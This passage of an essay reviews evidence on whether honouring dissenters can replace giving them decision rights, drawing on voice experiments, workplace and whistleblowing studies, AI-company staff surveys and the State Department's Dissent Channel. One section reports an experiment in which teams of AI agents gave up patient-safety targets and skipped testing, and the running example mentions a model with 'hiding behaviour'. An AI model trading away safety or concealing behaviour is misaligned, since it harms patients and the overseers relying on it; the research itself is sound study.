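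Two other experiments had results more favourable to appointing a critic. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) studied groups' tendency to seek information that supports the option they already favour, using 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. An appointed critic reduced this tendency somewhat, but real disagreement among the members reduced it more. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several rounds, to see whether they would keep investing in a losing one. Groups were less inclined to do so if their members had disagreed beforehand and one of them also played devil's advocate. An AI company could therefore reasonably appoint a critic when its engineers are already divided over a launch, but the appointment would be a poor substitute for engineers who disagree.

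### How managers rate a challenger

Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, compared challenging voice, which tries to change a policy or practice, with supportive voice, which defends it. Managers judged the challengers to be worse performers and were less likely to endorse their ideas.

The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* describes the three studies behind this finding. In the first, supervisors rated store managers across 281 restaurants, and the more challenging managers tended to get worse ratings. That alone proves little, because poor performers might also complain more. In the second, 45 business students and working professionals read about an employee who used one kind of voice or the other. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less inclined to adopt the challenger's ideas. In the third,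 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a new music department for a chain of bookshops, and the team leaders again gave challengers lower ratings and less support.

Recognition can help objectors gain decision rights only if managers are willing to give power to people who challenge them. NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) reports two later studies that measured this willingness. One followed 143 managers in China, all studying for business degrees, and 266 of their employees through three surveys in six weeks. The other asked 528 American adults to imagine leading a company and to say how far they would empower an employee. The researchers randomly varied how they described the employee's behaviour. In both studies, leaders saw people who raised concerns as a threat to their leadership and gave them less power. They gave more power to people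 who praised and encouraged them, and believed these people shared their goals.

The one exception was that leaders did not feel threatened by challengers who also helped them a great deal, for instance by taking on work when the leader was overloaded. So Ines might get further if she had spent the spring helping with her director's other projects. Thomson would have recognised the risk in this, since an engineer who makes herself useful to the people running a launch may find it harder to block it. The power in these studies was also the ordinary kind that bosses give subordinates, such as more freedom in their work. A leader who would happily give that to a helpful critic might still refuse her a veto over a release.

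Burris (2022), in *Agency to implement voice*, notes that some researchers have found that supervisors reward employees who speak up, because they see it as extra effort for the organisation, while others have found that supervisors rate them lower. Part of the disagreement is probably because studies mix suggestions with challenges. Objecting to a launch that the director has already promised to customers is about as challenging as speaking up gets, so the findings of lower ratings are probably the better guide to Ines's case.

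### An award given at random

Companies choose whom to honour, which makes it hard to tell what an award does. Prizewinners who stay longer and work harder might have done so anyway. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) avoided this problem by picking the winners at random.

The experiment took place on the German-language Wikipedia, which was losing too many of its new volunteer editors. Each month Gallus screened out vandals, advertisers and people who had barely contributed, which left about 370 newcomers who all deserved some thanks. She randomly chose 150 of them to receive an award called the Edelweiss with Star. Winners got a small picture and a message on their editor pages, and their pseudonyms appeared on a public list. The award brought no money and could hardly help anyone's career. The editors did not know that the winners were chosen at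 random or that they were in an experiment. Over eleven monthly rounds, 1,617 editors received the award and 2,390 comparable editors did not.

| What editors did afterwards | With award | Without award |
|---|---|---|
| Made any edit in the first month | 42% | 35% |
| Edited an article in the first month | 36% | 32% |
| Joined a discussion page in the first month | 19% | 13% |
| Worked on Wikipedia's policies or administration in the first month | 8% | 6% |
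| Made any edit in the fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| Made any edit in the fifth quarter | 21% | 20% |

About one winner in fourteen was active in the first month only because of the Edelweiss. The effect shrank but remained statistically significant for four quarters, and was not significant in the fifth. Some editors won further awards in the meantime, and praise from other users may have added to the effect of the first, so the later figures don't measure the Edelweiss alone.

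The rows on discussion and policy are the most interesting for objectors. Wikipedia's editors use discussion pages to argue about what articles should contain and which rules to follow. Award winners were more likely to join these discussions, which suggests that the honour didn't make them docile. This fits the idea that recognition draws people further into an organisation, where they may eventually want a say in how it works. It doesn't settle the matter, because the figures also include routine coordination, and an editor could join a discussion merely to agree. The award also thanked people for contributing, and an award for objecting, given by the people who had just overruled the objection, could work quite differently.

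Gallus is cautious about the result too. An earlier study by Restivo and van de Rijt had suggested that rewards can backfire with editors who don't yet belong to the core community, but the Edelweiss worked on complete newcomers. Gallus concludes that symbolic rewards can motivate even newcomers if the rewards show real appreciation, and points out that the Edelweiss, with its reputable jury, regular rounds and public list, was more formal than the rewards in the earlier study. The experiment did not test whether that formality explains the different result. The result also needs repeating because it is surprising. Gallus calculates that after an experiment like this, someone who had thought the effect had a one in ten chance of being real should raise that to about 69%, while someone who had thought it had a one in a hundred chance should raise that only to about 17%. Awards also lose their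 value if a company hands out too many, and past winners may resent being passed over the next time, so Gallus did not randomise the higher grades of the award.

### What people pay to keep a decision

If recognition could fully replace a decision right, people would want the right only for what it lets them obtain. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) tested whether that is the only reason people want such rights by having students in Zurich play for money in pairs.

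One member of each pair, the principal, began with the right to choose between two projects. Whoever held the right also decided how much to spend on raising the project's chance of success (their effort). The principal could keep the right or pass it to the other player, the agent, and had to state the lowest effort by the agent at which they would pass it on. At that level, the principal should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it away.

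Keeping control and giving it up each amount to a gamble with a known chance of success and known payoffs. In a second part of the experiment, the researchers showed the principals the same gambles without an agent or a decision to hold, and asked how much certain money each one was worth to them. A principal who cared only about money should have valued the two gambles equally. On average, though, principals would not give up control until the gamble they would face afterwards was worth 16.7% more to them than the one they would face by keeping it. They were giving up money to hold the decision. A dislike of risk can't explain the gap, because the same people priced both gambles.

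In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira reports similar experiments in France and Japan. Participants in both countries again put a significant value on control. The researchers tested whether the value they put on control came from a desire for power over others, for independence from others or for self-reliance, and only self-reliance made a significant difference.

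An award would not give Ines what these participants paid for, so she might still want a stop right even if her director almost always listened. But her director presumably likes holding decisions too, and already holds the one she wants. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to keep important decisions because giving them up costs profit. If directors are anything like the students in Zurich, some will keep decisions even when they would earn more by giving them up. A company that wants to hand over a stop right may therefore have to overcome more than a financial objection, though executives who mainly want to rely on their own judgement might mind a short delay less than a permanent veto.

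### Teams of AI agents

An experiment on AI agents, not people, bears on a related question, whether it helps to make one member of a team responsible for safety. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep costs below a limit that made this impossible, so they had to choose how much safety to give up. Teams of one manager and eight programmers generally gave up more than a single agent did. With the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent.

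Peer review among the agents did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems and could withhold approval until the programmer made changes. Telling every programmer to fix any safety problem they found, or to report it to the manager, did not reliably help either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points on average across five models, roughly matching a single agent. The effect was uneven, and on a second task, recommending news articles, a lead alone helped only some models. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a written statement of what the system had to do to be safe.

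The reviewers also had a small stop right, and it did them little good, so this result doesn't simply show that decision rights work better than discussion. Unlike the reviewers, the lead had both sole responsibility for the whole system and the power to repair it, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two. Much of the teams' trouble on the sepsis task came from agents who never tested the finished software or who left its faults to somebody else. Ines doesn't have that problem, because she has already tested the model and reported the fault.

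The agents also differed from people. All the agents in a team ran on the same Anthropic Claude model, and they had no careers to protect or grudges from earlier projects. When a prompt made one of them safety lead, the others had little reason to resent it. A human lead who rewrote a colleague's code the night before a launch would probably face more resentment. At most, the study gives companies a reason to test whether naming one responsible person works better than asking everyone to be vigilant.

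### Students, small sums and no careers at risk

Many of the human participants were students, and they had little to gain or lose. Lind's students were arguing over a few class schedules. The participants in Zurich could lose some money, but nobody outside the laboratory could get hurt. The experiments with employees, restaurant managers and Wikipedia editors show that some of the findings extend beyond students, though none of these people was trying to stop something they thought could kill people.

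That difference could matter a great deal to the finding about voice, because a student who disagrees about a goal probably has no moral conviction about it. Skitka and Mullen (2002) surveyed Americans before and after federal agents seized Elián González, a Cuban boy in a custody dispute, to return him to his father. People with strong moral convictions about where the boy belonged judged the outcome mostly by whether it was the one they wanted, and hardly at all by how fair they had thought the procedures were beforehand. An engineer who believes that a launch could kill people may likewise get little comfort from a fair hearing, though one who merely thinks that the tests were sloppy may be easier to satisfy.

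Laboratory participants also leave when the session ends. The students who criticised the experimenter's goal did not need a promotion from the experimenter, and Nemeth's dissenters never had to work with the group again. At an AI company, an objector may have shares she can't yet sell, a visa that depends on her job, and a manager who will write her next review. Those pressures could make a friendly hearing more valuable to her because it suggests she is safe. They could also keep her from admitting that the hearing changed nothing, a problem that laboratory ratings of fairness don't have.

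The experiments also omit the most useful comparison, in which an employer would randomly assign people who object to the same kind of decision to receive an award, a formal hearing or the right to delay the decision for ten days. Researchers could then see who objected again, who asked for more power, and which bad decisions went ahead anyway. A company could try this on small software releases, where a needless delay would do little harm, but the results might not hold for a launch on which its survival seemed to depend.

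## Surveys and workplace studies of what happens after people speak up

Workplace studies resemble Ines's situation more closely than laboratory studies do, because the people in them have jobs to lose and many have watched what happened to a colleague who objected. But researchers can seldom assign awards or vetoes at random in a real workplace, so it is harder to tell what caused what.

### Whether it feels safe

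In the 1990s the management scholar Amy Edmondson compared teams of hospital nurses and found that some talked openly about giving a patient the wrong drug and others kept it to themselves. One nurse said the drugs were so toxic that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while a nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team won't embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. To measure it, Edmondson asked members of 51 teams at a manufacturing company how far they agreed with seven statements, for instance that it is safe to take a risk on this team, or that members can bring up problems and tough issues. Teams with higher scores showed more learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback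 and talking about errors, and teams that showed more of it also performed better.

Edmondson also expected a second belief to matter, that the team could make good use of what people told it. Once psychological safety was taken into account, this belief was not separately associated with learning behaviour. This doesn't show that people who feel safe will speak up even if they expect no results, because the belief concerned only the team's competence. Ines, for example, may think her company is able to act on her logs but unwilling to.

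Later work has mostly confirmed the main result. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. The researchers predicted that psychological safety would be associated with more engagement, information sharing and learning, and with better performance. According to a summary in the State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered*, the data supported most of their predictions, though many of the relationships were only moderate.

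None of Edmondson's seven statements concerns who decides. A manager could listen warmly to everyone, do what the manager had already planned, and still lead a team with a perfect score. Frazier and colleagues also distinguish psychological safety, which is about how other people will react, from psychological empowerment, which is a feeling of control over one's own work and includes the belief that one has an impact. A board could conclude from a high safety score that Ines will probably tell her team about the hiding behaviour, but not that anyone will hold the release.

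Power may still affect how safe people feel. Frazier and colleagues predicted that people with more autonomy would feel safer because autonomy signals that their employer trusts them with important decisions. If that is right, a stop right could make Ines more candid about every launch, including the ones she never tries to stop. Aghion and Tirole's model of information sharing suggests the same.

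### Fear and futility

Fear is only one reason employees keep quiet. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 85% could recall at least one concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss. Interviewees could give more than one reason. Thirty percent feared being labelled a troublemaker or something similar, 28% feared damaging a relationship, 25% thought speaking up would achieve nothing, and 23% feared punishment.

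Forty interviews are too few to rank the reasons people keep quiet. Detert, Burris and Harrison described a larger American survey in *Debunking Four Myths About Employee Silence* (2010). More than a quarter of respondents had kept quiet about routine problems because they didn't want to waste their time, and nearly a fifth because they feared the consequences. Serious objections may well be different, because an engineer who thinks a launch could kill people has a much better reason to speak up even if it might be a waste of time.

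Fear and futility also seem to affect speaking up in different ways. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, argue that voice and silence are separate behaviours rather than two ends of one scale, since the same person can raise five concerns in a month and withhold a sixth. They found that people's belief that they have an impact is more closely connected with how much they say, while psychological safety is more closely connected with how much they hold back. A company that removes fear may therefore hear more of what its staff were hiding, but not many more ideas from people who think nobody will use them.

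Managers influence whether employees think speaking up is safe and worthwhile. In a study of 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain, Detert and Burris (2007) found that staff spoke up more to managers they considered open, largely because they felt safer with them, and that managers' behaviour mattered most for the best performers. But an open manager isn't enough if the decision lies higher up. In *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) found that employees also judge whether speaking up is safe or worthwhile from the behaviour of leaders two to five levels above them, whom they may hardly know. Even if her director listens well, Ines might keep quiet because of something the chief executive said at a company meeting last year.

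A promise not to punish objectors addresses fear, but it doesn't help an engineer who stays silent because she believes the launch date is fixed. Someone who is both afraid and convinced that objecting is futile will stay silent until both reasons are gone. An award could help with either, depending on what happened to the objection. If the chief executive honours an engineer but her colleagues know that the launch went ahead unchanged, they learn that objecting is safe but ineffective.

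*Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris, Harrison and Martin, 2013) comes close to testing whether the listener's authority makes a difference. The study followed 801 employees in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units later performed better if people took their ideas and concerns to the unit's leader, who could act on them, and worse if they took them to co-workers with little power to change anything. Causation could partly run the other way, since people in a badly led unit may complain to each other because they have given up on the leader. Measuring performance later reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. Still, the result fits the idea that an objection is more useful when it reaches someone with a decision right, even if the objector has none.

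### Asking without meaning to listen

De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012), in *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*, surveyed employees about whether their managers practised pseudo voice, which means asking for input without intending to consider it. Employees who thought so spoke up less, and their work groups had more conflict. The drop in speaking up seemed to account for at least part of the conflict, perhaps because people who stop taking complaints to their manager direct their frustration at each other.

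This looks like the opposite of what Lind and colleagues found in the laboratory, where students liked a procedure better when they could comment, even after the goal was set. Honesty may explain the difference. Lind's students could see that the experimenter had already set the goal, whereas in pseudo voice the manager pretends to be open to input, and employees who see through the pretence learn that their manager misled them. A director who tells Ines on Tuesday that the date is fixed, but still asks to understand her tests, may do less damage than one who falsely promises to keep an open mind.

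However, the survey measured what employees believed about their managers, and those beliefs can be wrong. A director might study Ines's logs for two days, conclude in good faith that the safeguards are adequate, and launch. Ines could mistake this for pseudo voice. A written answer that addresses her evidence would help her tell the difference, which is one reason the third rung of her ladder is worth more than it seems. Conflict may also come first, making people in quarrelsome groups quicker to suspect their managers of bad faith.

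### What happens to people who report

Objectors who go on to expose serious wrongdoing often face retaliation. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than the Securities and Exchange Commission did. Of the employees who were named, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties.

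The researchers had tried to screen out frivolous allegations, so most of these people were probably right about the fraud. But we can't use their experience to estimate how objectors in general fare. If an employee reports false invoices and the manager corrects them the same week, the case never appears in a study of public scandals. The 82% also excludes people who stayed anonymous, who presumably suffered less.

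Changed duties may matter more to a launch than dismissal does. If Ines's director moves her to another project, she keeps her salary, her title and any award she has won, but she loses access to the model and its logs. She never had a decision right for the director to take away, but in Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has lost the knowledge that gave her real authority.

The study also found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, against 14% in other industries. Health care fraud often cheats the government, and employees can sue on its behalf and keep a share of whatever it recovers. The prospect of money therefore seems to encourage employees to come forward, although health care differs from other industries in many ways. This reward also comes from a court after the government wins, so a company cannot use it to keep an employee quiet.

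Surveys of ordinary employees give very different rates of retaliation. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association that studies business conduct, found that 44% of American employees who had reported misconduct in 2017 said they had suffered retaliation. By 2020 the figure was 79%. Managers' behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much in three years, so some of the rise may come from how the surveys were done or from a change in what people counted as retaliation, which can include anything from being left out of a meeting to being fired.

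Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 26 samples with 18,781 people to find out who suffers retaliation. They found that circumstances, such as support from supervisors, predicted retaliation better than personal characteristics did. They also found that personality, workplace and the type of wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they actually had. This is a good reason to distrust the answers to the many surveys that ask employees what they would do.

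### Whether anyone acts on internal reports

Most employees who find something wrong tell the company first. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites figures from the American financial regulator for 2021. Three quarters of the whistleblowers who received an award from the regulator had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisation.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) is the largest study of what internal reporting achieves. It covers nearly two million internal reports by employees of more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports went on to have fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. In a 2018 summary of the research, Stubben and Welch wrote that each standard deviation of extra reports was associated with 6.9% fewer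 pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. A standard deviation here is roughly the gap between an average firm and one that gets more reports than five firms in six.

The obvious explanation is that managers read the reports and fixed the problems before anyone sued. The same pattern could arise in other ways:

- Well-run firms may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, with no connection between the two.
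- Employees who know that their colleagues use the hotline may behave better, even if managers seldom follow up.
- Staff who feel heard may be less inclined to sue or to call a regulator, even if the company has changed nothing.

The last of these explanations is the substitution hypothesis, and it would look like success in the data. Lind's experiment makes this explanation plausible, though it accounts for some of the figures better than others. An employee who feels heard might drop a claim for unfair dismissal, but customers and shareholders, who never had a hearing, would still sue over a faulty product. If lawsuits by outsiders fell as much as lawsuits by staff, that would be good evidence that managers had repaired something.

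Lawsuits and fines measure only harm that costs the firm money, so a company could have an excellent record on both and still put outsiders at risk. Many hotline reports are about how a manager or colleague treated the employee. A manager can resolve that kind of dispute by moving someone to another desk, which is much easier than responding to a safety objection by delaying a model the company has spent months on.

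Researchers would need to know what managers did with each objection to find out whether objections change decisions. AIWI asks AI companies to publish roughly this, including how many reports they received and resolved, what they fixed, how satisfied the people who reported were, and what share of them later left. It cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published some statistics about whistleblowing cases. When AIWI rated OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral in 2025, none published any information on outcomes. Anthropic has since published its whistleblowing policy, and according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, was keen to see whether it included a commitment to release such figures.

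### What AI company staff say

The first substantial evidence from inside AI companies is now mostly of historical interest. In 2023 and early 2024, Gladstone AI interviewed more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a report commissioned by the US State Department. Perrigo (2024) reported in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* that some of them privately described a lax approach to safety and weak measures for containing a dangerous system. Many were considering going public but expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did. This is another example of Thomson's effectiveness trap. Gladstone did not name the speakers or their companies, and people with worries had more reason to talk to its interviewers than people without.

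*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing unvested shares.

The 82% figure doesn't measure how many engineers at leading AI companies have hidden a danger. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so it would count someone who let an inflated claim in a sales presentation pass. "AI workers" also includes many more people than the staff who train the most advanced models. And because the question asked about staying silent when speaking up felt risky, it left out people who said nothing because they thought speaking up was pointless.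 The survey therefore can't show whether futility is a more common reason for silence in the industry than fear, although the two call for different remedies.

The answers about shares are more informative. In most of the older research, people feared for their job or their reputation with one boss. An AI engineer may hold shares worth several years' pay in a company whose value depends on its next release, so objecting to a launch can threaten her own wealth and that of everyone else in the meeting. No award could make up for that, and the right to stop a release might make it worse, because her colleagues would know who had delayed it.

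AIWI has collected a smaller amount of direct evidence on whether staff trust official channels. In its interviews with current and former insiders at the leading companies, a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. Others suspected that a report would be ineffective, or even a trap. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that the company automatically told managers when somebody took its training on internal reporting, which would discourage staff from finding out how to object. These are individual accounts, without figures for how common such experiences are, and AIWI campaigns for better protection. They do suggest that some staff are afraid to report concerns and some think reporting would be futile.

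In 2026 AIWI also published 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of people who spoke out, and observed that anonymous disclosure through journalists had far outpaced disclosure under people's own names within a year. It found that in most of the cases, people raised their concerns internally first and went outside after that failed. This doesn't show that internal channels usually fail, because an engineer who persuades her director to delay a release has no reason to call a journalist, and her case would never reach the collection.

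In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, wrote to the bodies that oversee safety there. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they could previously raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to do so. They are hardly neutral about their own dismissal, and they were describing other people's fears. But employees do learn from what happens to others, and anyone at OpenAI who had felt safe speaking up in September might reasonably have answered a survey differently a month later. The letter also mentions a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which 394 OpenAI employees had signed. Employees who would say nothing alone in a meeting may sign a petition when hundreds of others do.

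Executives may misjudge how safe employees feel raising concerns. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports a 2026 survey of 2,400 executives and employees at firms that use AI but mostly don't build it. In that survey, 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI, while 30% of employees felt unsafe reporting harm from it. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), which a law firm commissioned, covered more than 1,000 Americans and found that about a third feared negative consequences if they reported misconduct. AI companies could be worse than other employers, but the Movchan figure doesn't prove it, since the surveys asked different questions.

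AIWI and Coventry University have designed a more careful survey, now under way, for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, with questions about barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. To keep it anonymous, they don't record respondents' internet addresses or require them to name their employer. They screen out impostors with trivial questions that only an insider could answer. They say they won't compare companies. That will probably make people more willing to answer, but it means the results cannot show whether staff trust their channels more at a company where somebody can stop a launch.

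### Silence that leaves no record

In many of these studies, the same people describe both the cause and the effect. An employee who likes her manager may call the manager open, say she feels safe and remember herself as outspoken in the same survey. Edmondson partly avoided this problem by also asking people outside the teams to rate them, and the credit union researchers partly avoided it by measuring performance later. Neither approach rules out a third factor, such as a good manager who makes people feel safe and also makes good decisions.

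The number of reports is also hard to interpret without knowing how many concerns there were. Suppose that ten engineers at one company and forty at another notice something worrying. If each company receives ten reports, their records look the same, even though everyone spoke up at the first and only a quarter did at the second. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) noted that nobody had publicly reported a whistleblower or retaliation case at OpenAI since that summer. There may have been nothing to report, the company may have dealt with objections well, or people may have been too frightened or discouraged to object.

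Outsiders with access to staff could recover some of the missing information. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that independent reviewers check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules, in some versions by interviewing employees. They cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior managers, but warn that people may censor themselves. Reviewers could measure employee silence directly by asking engineers before each launch what worried them, then comparing the answers with what the managers who approved the launch had heard.

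## Government dissent channels and awards for dissent

American diplomats who think a policy is wrong can write to the Secretary of State to say so, and their union gives awards to diplomats who dissent well. Neither arrangement lets a diplomat block a policy. Both are more than fifty years old, so the State Department is probably the fullest example of an organisation where employees are recognised for dissent without gaining decision rights.

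### A right to an answer

The Dissent Channel came out of the same war that troubled Thomson and George Ball. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, recount that in 1970 more than fifty Foreign Service officers signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia. When it leaked, President Nixon rang a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that the department fire them all. The department kept them, and in February 1971 it gave officers the right to submit a dissenting statement without penalty. (Berndt is a historian at the State Department and Holzer used to oversee the channel, so they know the files well and have some reason to be fond of it.)

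The first instructions, in November 1971, told staff how to dissent but didn't require anyone to do anything about it. The chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected. The Open Forum wanted a named office to pass each dissent to a few senior officials and respond to its recommendations. In April 1972 the department created the channel and made an office responsible for both tasks. This entitled dissenting officers to a response but gave them no say in the decision.

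The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its staff manual, gives the steps as they stood that year:

1. An American citizen employed by the department, or by a related agency such as the aid agency USAID, writes a telegram or memo. Contractors, retired staff and foreign nationals may not. The subject must be foreign policy, and the author should have tried the ordinary routes first.
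2. The author needs nobody's approval. An ambassador who receives a message must send it on promptly, and doing so doesn't imply agreement.
3. The Policy Planning Staff, who are the Secretary's in-house advisers, immediately give copies to the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary and three other people, including the chair of the Open Forum.
4. The director of Policy Planning acknowledges the message within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The chair of the Open Forum has to clear the reply.

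Anyone who punishes a message's author or reveals the author's identity risks discipline that can include dismissal. Supervisors may not hold a message against its author in a performance review, and the department's inspector general investigates complaints. These protections rest on the Secretary's own power to manage the department, so the diplomats' rights are, in the terms Baker and colleagues use, on loan.

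If Ines worked at the State Department, she could raise her objection with its leaders without asking her director. But her model ships in a week, and a reply that took 30 to 60 working days would arrive five to eleven weeks after the launch. She would also have to keep working while she waited. The department tells job applicants that staff must defend American policy in public whatever their reservations, and may consider resigning if they can't.

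The Nixon administration told reporters that the channel would give rank-and-file diplomats more influence over policy. The Foreign Service Journal (2011), the magazine of the diplomats' union, calls that claim a distortion.

### Counting the cables

The figure usually given for the State Department's Dissent Channel is 123 cables from 1971 to 2011, with a peak of 28 in 1977. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files, almost nine a year on average from 1972 to 2017, with a peak of 33 in 1977.

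The lower total, 123, is hard to believe. The Washington Times (2013) obtained figures showing 38 cables in the seven years before 2007 and 42 from then until the middle of 2013. If about 30 of those 42 had arrived by the end of 2011, then about 68 cables arrived from 2000 through 2011. Another 48 came in three earlier years: 28 in 1977, 15 in 1981 and 5 in 1982. That leaves only about seven for the other 26 years before 2000, yet Berndt and Holzer count five in 1971 and 1972 alone.

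Both counts peak in 1977, when President Carter's officials encouraged people to use the channel, or at least attached no stigma to it. One prolific author accounts for some of the surge. After Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, many embassy staff concluded that the new leadership didn't want to hear from them and that writing a cable could lose them an ambassadorship. The numbers then fell from 15 to 5 in a year. This fits Detert and Treviño's finding that company employees judged the risk of speaking up partly from leaders far above them.

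The number of dissent cables is a poor guide to how much people disagree. In January 2017 about 1,000 diplomats signed one cable against President Trump's ban on travel from seven mostly Muslim countries, and it counts the same as a cable from a single officer. Staff are also supposed to use the channel only when ordinary discussion has failed, so a year with few cables doesn't necessarily mean people were afraid to write.

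### What became of the messages

The department doesn't publish the messages, so the Congressional Research Service (2017) found it difficult to judge their broad effect on policy. Berndt and Holzer are sure the messages have had an effect, and write that officials have adapted policies, changed timetables and brought other people into a discussion because of a dissent. They don't count these cases, and the recent files are still classified.

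The most famous dissent message predates the formal channel. In April 1971 staff at the American consulate in Dhaka, in what was then East Pakistan, urged Washington to act against the Pakistani army's killings, which they called genocide. Archer Blood, who ran the consulate, authorised the telegram. The administration did not change its policy, and it recalled Blood from Dhaka. The diplomats' union gave him its award for senior dissenters the same year. According to Berndt and Holzer, the telegram won support for the staff's view inside the State Department and helped to create the Dissent Channel.

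A 1992 cable against American inaction in Bosnia has a better reputation. Its admirers credit it with helping to bring about the Dayton Accords, which ended the war there. But the accords came three years later, after the United States had elected a new president, Bosnian Serb forces had massacred thousands of people at Srebrenica, and NATO had bombed the Bosnian Serbs. The cable may have made some officials readier to change their minds in response to these events. That would be real influence, but it would be almost impossible to separate from the effect of the events themselves.

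In 1994 four diplomats at the embassy in Dublin questioned the decision of their ambassador, Jean Kennedy Smith, to let Gerry Adams, the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, have a visa. Smith then gave two of them damaging performance reviews, and they lost access to embassy business they needed for their jobs. The inspector general investigated for a year and concluded that Smith had retaliated. The ban on reprisal made that finding possible but hadn't stopped Smith from writing the reviews, and Ines's director, who also writes her reviews, could do the same.

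The cable from Kabul is the closest to Ines's case, because it was a warning with a deadline. On 13 July 2021, diplomats there told the Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, that the Afghan government was at risk of collapse. It fell a month later. Policy Planning normally had thirty working days to send a substantive reply, so a reply sent on 24 August would have been on time but more than a week after the Taliban took the city. Blinken said that autumn that he read and responded to every dissent, and he told senators that he had factored what he read into his actions. So an accurate warning probably reached the person in charge in time, but the diplomats who sent it had no control over how fast the United States evacuated people.

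People know about these four messages because they leaked or became famous, so we can't tell from them how an ordinary message fares. The department declassified many of the early messages and replies in 2018, which would give a historian better evidence. The historian could record what each author asked for and whether policy moved that way within two years, then compare those policies with similar ones that drew no dissent.

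Part of the trouble may be the form of the message. In the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, written in 1984, a veteran official in Washington admits to leaving embassy cables unread when busy, and says that what makes a difference is an action memo, which requires a policy-maker to tick yes or no. A dissent message is more likely to be read than an ordinary cable, but nobody has to tick yes or no on it. An AI company could easily add this requirement. If Ines's objection were part of the launch form, whoever signed the form would have to accept or reject it by name before the release.

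### Prizes from colleagues

The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union and professional association, has given awards for dissent since 1968. There are now four, for entry-level, mid-level and senior officers and for specialists such as technology staff. Each comes with a trophy and $4,000. According to AFSA, winners must have had the courage to challenge the system from within, whatever the consequences. They may have objected to a management practice instead of a foreign policy, and they need not have used the Dissent Channel. Diplomats can't nominate themselves, and political appointees can't win.

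The condition "from within" is important because it excludes anyone who went to a newspaper. The prize rewards objectors for keeping their objections where leaders can reject them in private. In that respect it resembles the domestication Thomson described, although the winners are complimented by colleagues rather than by their boss, as Thomson's "favorite dove" was. As Frey and Gallus would expect, a young diplomat learns from the prize that other diplomats admire dissent. The prize is weaker evidence of the Secretary's attitude, although the department's director general co-sponsors the ceremony and Secretaries have often attended.

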